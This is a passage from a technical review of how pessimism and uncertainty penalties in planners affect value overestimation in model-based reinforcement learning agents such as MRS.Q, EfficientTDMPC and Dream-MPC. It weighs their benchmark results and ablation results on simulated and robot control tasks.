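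| Without return-weighted imitation | 272 ± 221 (15%) | 231 ± 72 (0%) |

Removing the penalty lowered the mean return on both tasks, and no run without it succeeded. These are the first results in this family to suggest that an agent learning online can benefit from a penalty in its acting planner, but they are weak. With three runs per version, the differences of 181 and 170 points are only about 1.2 and 1.5 times their standard errors. Boyalakuntla and colleagues also chose the two tasks because PL-MPC did well on them, which makes it more likely that the full version's scores there were partly luck.

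The penalty affects training as well as acting, because PL-MPC stores the penalised planner's distributions and executed actions, and the policy learns from both. A run without the penalty therefore differs in the data it collects, its policy targets and its behaviour at evaluation, and any of these could explain its lower return.

The effects of the three changes also don't simply add up. On the hurdle course, multi-step targets alone raised the baseline from 199 to 288, but removing them from the full agent also raised the mean. A penalty that helps alongside the other two changes might have no effect on plain TD-MPC2 or BMPC, or might make them worse.

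Boyalakuntla and colleagues also trained both agents in simulation to fit a wrench over a nut, then ran them on a real robot arm without further training. With the nut size used in training, PL-MPC succeeded in 74% of 31 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 61%. On two new sizes, the rates were 57% and 47%, over 30 trials each. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, and they tested only one trained agent per method.

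## MRS.Q: value overestimation caused by search

PL-MPC and the agent it builds on keep the policy network close to the planner's actions. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) asked why search, meaning planning over sampled action sequences, sometimes makes an agent worse. This led them to design MRS.Q, which makes value estimates more pessimistic rather than keeping the policy close to the planner's actions. It applies this pessimism both in the value targets and in the planner that chooses actions. They also trained a version without the pessimism in the planner.

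### Search with a perfect model

Search can fail even when the planner knows the dynamics and the true value of every state. Chang and colleagues show this with a chain of states in which one of A actions moves the agent a step forward and every other action sends it to a state it can never leave. Only the last state in the chain gives a reward. The planner draws m action sequences of length n uniformly at random and picks the one with the highest score.

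A sequence scores above zero only if all n of its actions are the right one, which has a probability of 1/Aⁿ. The chance that at least one of the m sequences qualifies is

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{1}{A^n}\Big)^m.$$

With ten actions and 1,000 sampled sequences, the planner is almost certain to find a good sequence of two steps. The chance is 63% for three steps, just under 10% for four, 1% for five and one in ten million for ten. For long sequences, each extra step needs ten times as many samples to keep the chance the same.

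As Chang and colleagues admit, an agent could solve this task by simply following the value function. Unlike this planner, TD-MPC2's also considers sequences suggested by the policy network and samples later rounds around the best earlier sequences, though resampling wouldn't help much in the chain, where all the failed sequences score zero. The example still gives a reason to keep the horizon short, apart from the build-up of model errors. The planner here fails because its search is too weak to find the good plan. Pessimism can't fix that, because the planner isn't overestimating any values, as one that exploits its model would.

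### Adding a planner to MR.Q

MR.Q, an agent from 2025, learns a model but doesn't plan with it. It trains networks to predict the next state and the reward in order to learn a useful compressed description of each state and action. Two value networks learn from that description, and a policy network chooses the actions. These are all the components a planner needs. Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and used it to choose the actions in the environment.

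The MRS.Q paper measured two kinds of error in MR.Q and TD-MPC2 on 17 tasks: the error in the predicted states over three steps, and the difference between the planner's score for a plan and the real return. MR.Q had the smaller prediction error on 13 tasks and the smaller score error on 11. Yet adding the planner lowered MR.Q's return on 16 of the 17 tasks, while TD-MPC2 did better with the planner on 12. Some of MR.Q's drops were severe, such as from 6,039 to 169 on Walker2d and from 868 to 111 on a task in which a humanoid has to stand.

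So a planner can do harm even when the model is fairly accurate, but this doesn't mean model errors are harmless. Chang and colleagues note that the two agents trained on different data, which complicates the comparison. The score error is also an absolute value, so it counts underrated and overrated plans alike, although only overrating makes the search more likely to choose a plan. Boyalakuntla and colleagues cite a related result by Palenicek and colleagues, who added increasing numbers of predicted rewards to value targets and found diminishing gains even with a perfect model.

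In these comparisons the planner acts throughout training, so MR.Q's losses could come from bad choices at evaluation or from what the networks learned from the planner's data. Goh and colleagues, by contrast, switched the planner on and off in TD-MPC2 agents that had already been trained.

### How the planner's data inflate the value estimates

Chang and colleagues attribute the overestimation to the training data. As in TD-MPC2, the planner chooses the actions in the replay buffer, while the value targets use the policy's actions. Running the planner for the targets as well would remove the mismatch, but it would require a search for each of the 256 examples in every update.

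Suppose the planner reaches state s′ and takes action b, while the policy would have taken c. If the value network overestimates c by 5, the buffer has no outcome for c that could correct the error, because it records only what followed b. With γ = 0.99, the target for the step into s′ is 4.95 too high, and after enough updates the estimate for a state ten steps earlier can be about 4.5 too high. In ordinary MR.Q, the policy would soon take c, apart from a little added noise, and the poor outcome would correct the estimate.

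Lin and colleagues had found that TD-MPC2's value networks overestimated the value of the policy network. Chang and colleagues found that the estimates can be too high even for the agent when it acts with its planner. They compared the value networks' estimates with the actual discounted returns, and MR.Q's overestimation rose sharply when the planner collected the data. This is evidence about training because it concerns what the networks learned, not only which actions the planner picks at the end.

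The overestimation also tended to be larger where planning lowered the return. TD-MPC2's error was usually much smaller than that of MR.Q with a planner, but it was large on the five tasks where planning lowered TD-MPC2's return. On Ant, the only task where planning helped MR.Q, the error was smaller with the planner than without it. However, low returns could partly explain the large errors, because a low real return inflates these percentages, as it did those of Lin and colleagues.

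Data from a planner can also make value estimates more accurate. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports a test on a dog-running task in which TD-MPC2's value networks were used to estimate the value of a much stronger BMPC agent's actions. Networks from a TD-MPC2 agent trained without a planner gave all the episodes about the same value, which was far too low, probably because their training data had never included actions that led to high returns. Networks from an agent trained with the planner also gave values that were too low, but the errors were much smaller.

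The two results are compatible. The planner's data includes good actions that the policy would have missed and excludes bad ones that the policy would have tried. Fixing the overestimation could therefore hurt if it also made the planner explore less.

### The minimum over ten value networks

MRS.Q adds TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and increases the number of value networks from two to ten. Wherever it needs the value of an action chosen by the policy, it takes the lowest of the ten estimates. The value target becomes

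$$y=r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,10}Q_i(s',\pi(s')),$$

and the planner's score for a three-step plan becomes

$$\sum_{h=0}^{2}\gamma^hR(z_h,a_h)+\gamma^3\min_{i=1,\dots,10}Q_i(z_3,\pi(z_3)).$$

If the value estimates are roughly normally distributed, the lowest of MRS.Q's ten is on average about 1.54 standard deviations below their mean. TD-MPC2's training targets use the lower of two estimates, which is on average about 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, and its planner uses an average. MRS.Q is therefore more pessimistic in both its training targets and its planning.

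Using the minimum value estimate instead of the average can change which plan the planner picks. Suppose one plan collects 3 in predicted rewards and ends in a state that the networks rate at 50 on average and 49 at the lowest. Another collects 1 and ends in a state with an average rating of 53 and a lowest rating of 44. With γ = 0.99, a planner that uses the average scores the plans 51.5 and 52.4 and picks the second. A planner that uses the minimum scores them 50.5 and 43.7 and picks the first. Chang and colleagues wanted this effect because a search can otherwise favor an inflated terminal value over predicted rewards. As in TD-MPC2, errors in the single dynamics model can still go uncorrected.

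They chose this remedy over a constraint on the policy because the planner's choices are unstable. Over intervals of 1,000 training steps, the planner's chosen actions changed much more than the policy network's, so a policy that copies the planner would have to follow a moving target. Some of this change may be noise, since the planner draws its final action at random from the best candidates. This noise is less of a problem for a policy that learns from many examples.

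The variation also provides exploration. MRS.Q omits the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions, and restoring it lowered the average score slightly on all four benchmarks. MRS.Q also encodes states differently from MR.Q and, in training, gives more weight to predicting the next state and the end of an episode.

### Returns on four benchmarks

Chang and colleagues trained each agent ten times per task for a million steps. They split HumanoidBench into versions with and without hands, each with the same 14 tasks. In the table, a Gym score of 1 matches the performance of TD3, an older model-free agent, and the other scores are average returns divided by 1,000.

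| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with planner | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q has the highest average on three benchmarks, but its lead is clear only for the humanoid with hands. Its confidence interval overlaps with MR.Q's on Gym and with TD-MPC2's on the humanoid without hands. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q recovers most of the performance that MR.Q loses with the planner, but it still scores below MR.Q without the planner.

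The planner also sometimes helped MR.Q. On the HumanoidBench tasks with hands, it raised the score from 0.31 to 0.38 without any extra pessimism. MRS.Q scored 0.58, but its design doesn't explain all of the further gain, because both versions of MR.Q repeated each chosen action for two time steps on HumanoidBench, while MRS.Q chose a new action at every step.

A test with TD-MPC2 suggests that the minimum is useful outside MR.Q. Taking the minimum over ten value networks raised TD-MPC2's average return from 781 to 813 on the Control Suite, from 580 to 598 on the humanoid without hands, and from 216 to 329 on the humanoid with hands. The difference without hands is within the uncertainty. Much of the gain on the Control Suite came from the task of making a dog stand, where the return rose from 443 to 813, though with wide confidence intervals.

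### Removing the minimum

To find out what the minimum contributes, Chang and colleagues weakened it in three ways and trained each version five times. The table shows the change in score relative to the full MRS.Q. In the last row, the planner averages the ten estimates while the value targets keep the minimum, so pessimism is removed only from the planner used for acting.

| Change to MRS.Q | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
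|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two value networks in total | −0.63 | −0.04 | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Lower of two picked at random from ten | −0.49 | +0.01 | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Average of ten in the planner | −0.33 or −0.72 | −0.02 or +0.01 | −0.04 | −0.19 |

Two entries list two numbers each because the published summary disagrees with the results for individual tasks. The first number comes from the summary and the second from the individual results. With either number, averaging in the planner reduces performance a lot on Gym and hardly at all on the Control Suite.

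Removing pessimism from the planner cut the average return for the humanoid with hands by a third, from 575 to 381. The largest drops were on running (783 to 142), walking (812 to 296) and moving between poles (833 to 341). It made little difference on other tasks, such as simple sitting (928 to 894).

Chang and colleagues suggest that pessimism matters most when the body has many joints and a mistake can end the episode early. The Control Suite has no early endings, and its rewards are often smoother. The two versions of HumanoidBench have the same tasks, but taking the minimum value estimate during planning helped much more in the version with hands, so the number of joints probably matters on its own.

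The Control Suite average hides large effects in both directions. The next table shows three tasks that pessimism hurt and two that it helped, chosen for their large effects, and the average over all 28 tasks. In the first four score columns, pessimism increases from left to right in the targets and the planner together. In the last column, the targets still use the minimum over ten, but the planner does not.

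| Task | 2 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks (MRS.Q) | 20 networks | 10, averaged in the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, swing up | 604 | 516 | 468 | 304 | 644 |
| Pendulum, swing up | 829 | 605 | 577 | 424 | 832 |
| Hopper, hop | 379 | 362 | 267 | 149 | 405 |
| Humanoid, stand | 464 | 814 | 915 | 915 | 733 |
| Humanoid, walk | 527 | 818 | 833 | 811 | 726 |
| Average of 28 tasks | 768 | 807 | 807 | 776 | 813 |

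On the first three tasks, the return fell steadily as pessimism increased, and using the average instead of the minimum in the planner alone undid the loss. The value targets stayed as pessimistic as before, which suggests that pessimism in the planner caused the harm. One likely explanation is that the planner avoided uncertain states that the agent had to pass through to learn the task. The humanoid needed at least five networks to do well, and it did worse when the planner averaged ten networks. Its body gives a search many more ways to find an overrated plan. The intervals are wide on some of these tasks, especially with 20 networks, but results for the minimum and the average in the planner differ clearly on the acrobot, pendulum and standing humanoid.

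### Better data or better choices

Averaging in the planner is a more thorough test of pessimism during acting than PL-MPC's ablation, with five runs per version instead of three and dozens of tasks instead of two. On the humanoid with hands, pessimism during acting helped even though the value targets were already strongly pessimistic, so pessimistic targets alone were not enough, at least for that body.

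The second and third rows of the ablation table support this. Switching from the lowest of ten estimates to the lower of a random two reduced performance on that benchmark as much as averaging the estimates in the planner did. If the planner also used the random pair, as the description implies, then strong pessimism in the targets with a neutral planner did no better than mild pessimism in both the targets and the planner.

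But as in PL-MPC's ablation, the planner that acts also collects the training data. The return on the walking task fell from 812 to 296, perhaps because the averaging planner made worse choices with equally good networks. That planner may also have led the agent into falls and unfamiliar states throughout training, leaving the networks too poor for any planner to walk well with them.

MRS.Q's value estimates were much closer to the real returns than those of MR.Q with a planner. But MRS.Q has more pessimistic targets as well as a more pessimistic planner, and the measurements don't separate their effects. The lower overestimation could come from the targets alone.

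The cause of the harm on the acrobot and pendulum is just as unclear. The minimum may have kept the agent from collecting useful data, in which case an agent trained with an averaging planner could use the minimum at evaluation without much loss. Or it may have led the planner to reject good plans, in which case it would do harm at evaluation too.

Final returns can't show whether the minimum improves the training data or the choice of actions at evaluation. As with the fine-tuned robot arm and COPlanner, that would require evaluating the same frozen networks with both planners. If the walking agent trained with the minimum still scored about 800 with an averaging planner, the benefit would come from the data, whereas a drop to about 300 would mean it came from the choice of actions at evaluation. Chang and colleagues don't report such a test.

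## EfficientTDMPC: pessimism when policy targets are recomputed

In MRS.Q, the pessimistic planner chooses every action the agent executes, so it changes both the agent's behaviour and the training data. EfficientTDMPC plans pessimistically only during reanalyze, when it plans again from stored states to refresh the policy network's targets. It applies no penalty when choosing actions to execute, so pessimism can help only by changing what the networks learn.

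In *EfficientTDMPC*, a master's thesis on an earlier version of the agent, Evers (2026) gives an intuitive reason for treating the two planners differently. When the acting planner exploits an error, the agent collects data that correct it. A plan made during reanalyze only provides a training target for the policy, and Evers expects that training the policy on overrated actions would destabilise the value networks.

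### Eight estimates of one plan

EfficientTDMPC replaces BMPC's single dynamics network with four and keeps its two value networks. To score a plan, the agent runs it through each of them separately, and both value networks then rate each of the four end states. Dynamics network i and value network j together give the estimate

$$\hat Q_{ij}=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h R(z^i_h,a_h)+\gamma^H V_j(z^i_H),\qquad z^i_{h+1}=f_i(z^i_h,a_h).$$

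Each rollout stays with its own dynamics network to the end, so a small early difference between the networks can grow over the course of the plan. The plan's average score is

$$\bar Q=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\hat Q_{ij}.$$

The acting planner looks six steps ahead and averages this score over plan lengths of one to six. The first predicted reward counts in all six scores and the last in only one, so to score well a plan must pass through highly rated states, not just end in one. During reanalyze, the planner looks three steps ahead and uses only the score at the end, which saves computation.

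### How the ensemble trains

For each training example, the agent takes a short stretch of recorded experience and encodes its first state. Every dynamics network then follows the recorded actions from there and predicts the states along the way. The agent trains on three kinds of error:

- the distance between each predicted state and the encoding of the state that actually followed,
- the error in the reward predicted from each of those states,
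- the error in the value predicted from each of those states, compared with the value target for the actual state.

Training on the reward and value errors also updates the encoder and the dynamics networks, so the model learns to preserve the information that matters for predicting the return, which makes it what researchers call a value-equivalent model. Evers and colleagues believe they are the first to train an ensemble of dynamics networks this way.

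Both value networks learn from the predictions of all four dynamics networks. Evers suggests that this makes them less dependent on the mistakes of any one dynamics network, but calls the explanation informal. It probably also affects what disagreement among the estimates means. For recorded actions, training moves all eight estimates toward the same number, even where the four predicted states differ. It doesn't do this for actions unlike any in the replay buffer, so those estimates can diverge. A wide spread should therefore indicate that the networks had little training on similar actions, but it can't be used to detect an error in their shared target.

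That target is

$$y(z)=R(z,a)+\gamma\,\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{4}\bar V\big(f_i(z,a)\big),\qquad a\sim\pi(z),$$

where V̄ is the average of slowly updated copies of the two value networks. Only the state z comes from the replay buffer. The policy supplies the action, and the model predicts both the reward and the next state. BMPC introduced such imagined targets because its value networks rate states, not pairs of states and actions. The value of a state should reflect what the current policy would do there, and the recorded action came from an older planner.

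Unlike the targets in TD-MPC2 and MRS.Q, this target takes no minimum. It also includes no penalty, so pessimism can affect the value networks only through the action a, which depends on what the policy has learned from the planner.

### The penalised score

During reanalyze, the planner measures the spread of the eight estimates by

$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac{1}{8\cdot 7}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\big(\hat Q_{ij}-\bar Q\big)^2$$

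and ranks plans by

$$\bar Q-\beta\hat\sigma.$$

Dividing the sum by 7 gives the sample variance of the estimates, and dividing that by 8 gives the variance of their mean. The penalty is therefore β times the standard error of the mean, or about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the estimates at the default β of 10.

Suppose plan A has a mean of 100 and its estimates have a standard deviation of 2, while plan B has a mean of 104 and a standard deviation of 5. These are their scores at the five values of β that Evers and colleagues tried:

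| β | Plan A | Plan B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 104.0 | B |
| 1 | 99.3 | 102.2 | B |
| 3 | 97.9 | 98.7 | B |
| 10 | 92.9 | 86.3 | A |
| 30 | 78.8 | 51.0 | A |

The ranking reverses at a β of about 3.8.

The formula treats the eight estimates as independent, but they share networks, so it understates the uncertainty by an amount that depends on which networks differ. If only the two value networks differ, there are just two distinct estimates, and the formula gives a standard error that is too small by a factor of √7, or about 2.6. If only the four dynamics networks differ, the factor is about 1.5. A β of 10 then amounts to roughly 3.8 correctly computed standard errors in the first case and 6.5 in the second.

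A larger β can make up for an underestimate that is the same for every plan but not for one that varies, so the planner penalises disagreement between the value networks too lightly compared with disagreement between the dynamics networks.

### From policy target to value target

The penalty is meant to work in three steps. First, the planner rejects an uncertain plan and stores a safer one as the policy target. The policy network then learns to imitate the safer plan. When the agent next computes a value target for that state, the policy supplies the safer action, whose reward and next state the model should predict more accurately.

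Suppose the true values of plans A and B are 99 and 95. Without a penalty, reanalyze trains the policy to follow B, and the value target for the state is about 104, which is 9 above B's true value. With γ = 0.99, the target for the state one step earlier is then about 8.9 too high. With β = 10, the policy learns to follow A, and the value target is about 100, which is 1 too high.

The target in the second case is 100, not A's penalised score of 92.9, because the planner uses the penalty only to choose the plan. MRS.Q includes the deduction in each value target, so it carries over to earlier states. EfficientTDMPC's values can still fall when the penalty is on, but only because the policy has learned a more cautious action to which the networks assign a lower value.

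The policy learns from both penalised and unpenalised plans. Each new step enters the replay buffer with the unpenalised plan the agent used when it acted, and reanalyze later replaces that plan with a penalised one. Like BMPC, the agent refreshes about two stored states for each new step. If it draws those states uniformly and keeps its whole history, roughly a third of the stored plans at any time are still the original ones. An advantage of the original plans is that the agent executed an action from each and recorded the result.

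Evers presents the penalty as an alternative to the approach of TD-M(PC)² and BOOM, which tie the policy to recorded actions. A penalised plan comes from the current networks but should stay near actions they have trained on. A larger β would probably make the planner favour familiar actions more strongly over good ones.

A cautious policy also affects the acting planner because it supplies candidate plans and influences the terminal value. A state from which only a risky action pays off gets a low terminal value, so the acting planner is less likely to choose plans that lead there.

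### What the simulator check says about reanalyze

When Evers and colleagues checked plans in the simulator, those optimised for a single pair of networks were often worse than the policy's own action, which is the problem the penalty addresses. If the planner is acting, such a plan loses a few steps of reward. During reanalyze, the plan becomes a policy target, so training would replace the policy's action with a worse one. Averaging over all eight estimates reduced this exploitation of a single pair.

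The check used the same small search budget as EfficientTDMPC's reanalyze planner, with 64 candidate plans and eight elites. The agents were saved early in training, after 50,000 steps, on three tasks (a reaching arm, a walking quadruped and a standing dog) and after 300,000 steps on the fourth (a walking humanoid). The errors may be smaller in agents that have trained for longer.

Evers and colleagues scaled each plan's advantage over the policy's action from three steps up to an episode of 500, which can make the reported errors look larger than they would be over a real episode. If they scaled it proportionally, a difference of 0.6 over three steps is reported as 100. Few real plans would keep such an advantage or loss for a whole episode, but the scaling doesn't affect which plans did better.

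Neither set of plans used a penalty, so the check supports averaging, not pessimism. It shows that a planner with the reanalyze budget can exploit a single pair of networks, and that some gap between prediction and outcome remains after averaging. Scoring a third set of plans, made with β = 10, would have shown whether the penalty closes that gap.

The closest evidence is a set of examples from twelve stored states on three of the same tasks. For each state, Evers and colleagues made one plan without the penalty and one with it, then plotted the paths that the four dynamics networks predicted for each plan. The paths tended to stay closer together under the penalised plan, even when its predicted return was competitive. This confirms that the planner can find plans on which the networks agree, but because the penalty rewards agreement directly, it is little evidence of whether those plans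 are better.

### Tasks that can end early gain

To test the penalty itself, Evers and colleagues trained agents with β = 10 and with β = 0 on eight tasks, eight times for each setting. They compared the areas under the learning curves, which reflect both how quickly an agent learns and its final return.

| Task | Benchmark | Can end early | Benefit from the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with hands, walking | HumanoidBench | Yes | Yes |
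| Humanoid with hands, sitting | HumanoidBench | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid with hands, moving between poles | HumanoidBench | Yes | Yes |
| Humanoid with hands, crawling | HumanoidBench | No | No |
| Reaching arm, hard version | Control Suite | No | No |
| Quadruped, walking | Control Suite | No | No |
| Dog, running | Control Suite | No | No |
| Humanoid, walking | Control Suite | No | No |

The tasks that gained are exactly those in which an episode can end early, for instance when the humanoid falls. Evers and colleagues therefore set β = 10 on these tasks and β = 0 on all others in the final agent.

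The eight tasks support the rule less strongly than their number suggests. All three tasks that gained from pessimism come from HumanoidBench and use the same body, while four of the five that didn't gain come from the Control Suite. The two benchmarks differ in their bodies and rewards as well as in whether episodes end early, and Chang and colleagues had already found pessimism more useful on HumanoidBench. In the thesis, Evers set the penalty by benchmark, with β = 10 on HumanoidBench and 0 on the Control Suite. That simpler rule fits seven of the eight tasks equally well.

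Crawling is the only task that distinguishes the two rules. It uses the same humanoid with 61 action dimensions, but its episodes don't end early, and the penalty didn't help. This counts against the idea that having many joints is enough to make pessimism useful. However, crawling also left less room for improvement. In the thesis, BMPC's final return was 921 on crawling, compared with 757 on walking and 606 on moving between poles. A return much above 900 is close to the best that any agent achieves on these tasks, so an agent that reaches it could still learn faster but couldn't finish much higher.

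Evers and colleagues also varied β on the walking task, with six training runs for each of the values 0, 1, 3, 10 and 30. Moderate values improved on β = 0, and 10 was best. At 30 the agent did worse than at 10 but still better than without a penalty. Because the choice of β = 10 rests on this task, the walking result in the eight-task comparison is probably somewhat too favorable. The results for sitting and poles are less subject to this bias, because those tasks did not guide the choice of β in the published sweeps.

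The good result with a coefficient of 30 is surprising, since the planner then subtracts more than ten ordinary standard deviations and the predicted return has little effect on its choices. In the offline TD-MPC2 experiment, too large a penalty made the frozen agent perform worse than it did with no penalty. A large coefficient may do less harm in EfficientTDMPC because its acting planner can still choose an uncertain plan and the deductions don't build up in the value targets.

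The tolerance doesn't extend to every task. In the thesis's sweep over the same five values, larger coefficients lowered the running dog's return and had mixed effects on the reaching arm. The dog result bears on whether pessimism did harm on some Control Suite tasks through poor choices or through poor data, which MRS.Q left open. The dog's planner applied no penalty when it acted, so pessimistic policy targets can do harm by themselves, through what the policy and value networks learn.

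### Why early endings might matter

Evers and colleagues report the pattern without testing its cause. One possible reason is the amount of return lost to a mistake. If a humanoid earns a reward of up to 1 at every step and γ is 0.99, it can lose a discounted return of 100 when a fall ends the episode. It loses less than 10 if it stumbles, misses ten steps of reward and then recovers. An overrated action is therefore much more harmful as a policy target if it leads to a fall.

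That explanation is incomplete. If the eight estimates were right on average about the risk of falling, their mean would already account for that risk, and a penalty would only make the policy too cautious. The penalty should help most if the networks systematically underestimate the risk.

The networks may well overestimate the value of states in which the humanoid has fallen. When a fall ends an episode, the replay buffer contains nothing about what would have followed, so the networks have few examples of a humanoid on the ground. Evers and colleagues list training losses for predicting states, rewards and values, but none for predicting whether the episode ends. If the agent has no other way of representing an ending, it computes the value of a fallen state as though the episode continued. Disagreement among the dynamics networks might then serve as a warning, since a small difference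 in the predicted posture can decide whether the humanoid stays up. This is an inference from the design, and the experiments do not test it.

Caution may also do more harm on tasks where episodes can't end early. On these tasks, an agent can try an action whose value it overestimates and still go on collecting data, and some tasks may require it to pass through states that its networks can't yet predict. Evers describes the penalty as a trade-off between seeking a high return and avoiding an uncertain estimate, and expects the best balance to differ between tasks.

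A direct test would be to train the walking humanoid with early endings switched off and nothing else changed. If the penalty still helped, the cause would have to be something else about the task, such as the difficulty of balancing. Evers and colleagues caution that they have not yet shown their rule works on other benchmarks.

The rule is still practical, because a designer usually knows before training whether an episode can end early and can therefore choose between 0 and 10 without trial runs.

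### Pessimism's share of the overall gain

EfficientTDMPC reached BMPC's final average performance with 57% fewer environment steps. The average gives equal weight to HumanoidBench and the Control Suite. EfficientTDMPC did not use the pessimism penalty on any Control Suite task, so pessimism could have contributed to this result only through the HumanoidBench tasks that can end early.

Most of the measured improvement comes from other changes. On five tasks, Evers and colleagues started from BMPC and added their changes one after another:

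1. They adopted practical improvements, such as a longer planning horizon and storing each step at once instead of waiting for the episode to end.
2. They averaged the acting planner's score over several plan lengths.
3. They replaced the single dynamics network with four.

Together these steps, which did not include the penalty, raised the area under the learning curve by 56%. In a separate test, adding dynamics networks to BMPC without the other changes raised the area by 10% with two networks, 22% with four and 33% with eight. Averaging over the ensemble therefore helps without pessimism, which is consistent with the simulator check.

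Pessimism probably matters more on HumanoidBench, where Evers considers it likely that the penalty accounts for a large part of the improvement. In the thesis, EfficientTDMPC used the penalty on every HumanoidBench task. Its final return was 787 on running, compared with 116 for BMPC, but 1,978 on reaching, compared with 4,052. The published comparison can't confirm Evers's view, because the two agents differ in too many other ways to attribute either result to the penalty alone.

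The effects of the ensemble and the penalty are also hard to separate, because the planner computes the penalty from the ensemble's disagreement. With BMPC's single dynamics network, the penalty could use only the disagreement between two value networks, which would miss errors in the predicted states. Evers notes that the thesis does not test whether the value networks' disagreement would have been enough. Some of the ensemble's benefit on tasks that can end early may therefore come from making the penalty more informative, as well as from averaging.

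## Dream-MPC: an uncertainty penalty in the acting planner

When a penalised planner also collects the training data, a higher return can come from better data or from better choices of action. *Dream-MPC*, a 2026 paper by Jonathan Spieler and Sven Behnke, helps to separate the two. They took agents that had learned online without a planner penalty, froze the networks, and then added a penalty to the planner that chose the actions. The paper is mainly about a new planner that improves a handful of plans by following gradients. They also tried the penalty in the sampling planners of TD-MPC2 and BMPC, and those results are more informative about pessimism.

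### One gradient step from the policy

The world model consists of neural networks, so a planner can calculate how a small change to each action would change a plan's score. Gradient ascent shifts the actions in the direction that raises the score fastest. Dream-MPC makes each decision in four steps:

1. It runs the policy network through the world model to produce five candidate plans, each three steps long.
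2. It blends each action with the one it had already planned for that moment, giving the older action a weight of 10%.
3. It scores each plan and moves the plan's actions one step along the gradient.
4. It executes the first action of the plan with the highest score.

This takes 15 evaluations of the model per decision, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2's planner. The score is

$$J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\big(\gamma^hR(z_h,a_h)-\lambda u_h\big)+\gamma^HQ(z_H,a_H)-\lambda u_H,\qquad u_h=\operatorname{mean}_iQ_i\cdot\operatorname{std}_iQ_i,$$

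with λ = 0.01 on every task. The penalty both bends the gradient toward actions on which the value networks agree and affects which of the five plans wins.

Spieler and Behnke added the uncertainty penalty because Lin and colleagues had found that TD-MPC2 overestimates values. They took the formula from Hansen and colleagues' offline experiment.

### A penalty that grows with the square of the return

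Including the mean probably doesn't achieve what Hansen and colleagues intended, which was to let one coefficient work for tasks with very different returns. The standard deviation already grows in proportion to the returns, so a penalty that uses it alone keeps the same relative weight when all rewards are multiplied by ten. Multiplying by the mean makes the penalty a hundred times larger, while the returns grow only tenfold.

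Suppose the value networks estimate the value of one plan at 100 with a standard deviation of 2, and another at 104 with a standard deviation of 5. Counting a single penalty and ignoring discounting, the plans score 98 and 98.8, so the second wins. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the scores become 800 and 520, and the first wins. Under an ordinary penalty with a coefficient of 1, the second plan would score higher in both cases.

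If the mean is negative, as it could be in a task that gives a negative reward at every step, the penalty becomes a bonus. When the mean is close to zero, the penalty almost disappears, however much the networks disagree. Spieler and Behnke report no negative average returns, so the change of sign probably had little effect on their results. But the penalty also grows with the return, which may have mattered a good deal.

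### Removing the penalty from the gradient planner

For the main ablation, Spieler and Behnke ran the gradient planner on trained BMPC agents, with and without the penalty. Because the networks were no longer being trained, the penalty could affect only the choice of actions. Each entry gives the mean and standard deviation for three training runs with ten test episodes each. The score for button press, a robot-arm task from Meta-World, is a success rate, and the other scores are returns.

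| Task | With penalty | Without penalty | Policy network alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot, swing up | 596 ± 50 | 583 ± 58 | 564 ± 52 |
| Humanoid, run | 531 ± 38 | 524 ± 39 | 458 ± 15 |
| Button press | 0.67 ± 0.47 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |
| Humanoid with hands, reach | 4,348 ± 215 | 4,239 ± 232 | 2,117 ± 309 |

The penalty made no measurable difference here. The three gains in return are all smaller than their standard errors. The large loss on button press is based on only three runs, and their mean of 0.67 and standard deviation of 0.47 imply that two agents always succeeded and one never did. On reach, where planning doubled the policy's return, the planner achieved about 95% of that gain without the penalty.

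The planner starts from five policy rollouts and takes one short step, which leaves little room for error, so the penalty may have had little to prevent. When Spieler and Behnke started the search from random action sequences instead, with 512 candidates and five gradient steps, the return fell to 7 on the humanoid's running task and to 842 on reach. They don't mention changing the penalty for this test. If the penalty was still on, it didn't prevent these lower returns when the search began far from the policy.

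### The same penalty in the sampling planners

TD-MPC2 and BMPC search much more widely, so a penalty can have more effect on which actions they choose. Spieler and Behnke added the uncertainty penalty to both planners, again with λ = 0.01 and only after training. They report averages over eight tasks from each of three benchmarks. The last column is calculated from their results for individual tasks and leaves out reach.

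| Planner | Control Suite | Meta-World | HumanoidBench | HumanoidBench without reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 657 | 0.67 | 761 | 150 |
| TD-MPC2 with penalty | 652 | 0.62 | 166 | 133 |
| BMPC | 711 | 0.58 | 769 | 289 |
| BMPC with penalty | 712 | 0.67 | 608 | 370 |

Dream-MPC concludes that the penalty slightly improves BMPC except on HumanoidBench, and that it makes TD-MPC2 worse on all three benchmarks. The averages show this, but one task, reach, dominates the HumanoidBench average because its returns run into the thousands, while those on the other seven tasks run only into the hundreds. Reach accounts for 97% of TD-MPC2's drop on HumanoidBench and hides a 28% improvement for BMPC on the other seven tasks.

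| HumanoidBench task | TD-MPC2 | With penalty | BMPC | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, hard | 92 | 94 | 81 | 80 |
| Balance, simple | 240 | 208 | 489 | 778 |
| Hurdle | 78 | 73 | 120 | 175 |
| Maze | 169 | 115 | 349 | 347 |
| Reach | 5,037 | 399 | 4,125 | 2,279 |
| Run | 136 | 99 | 139 | 222 |
| Slide | 237 | 248 | 442 | 553 |
| Stair | 100 | 91 | 403 | 432 |

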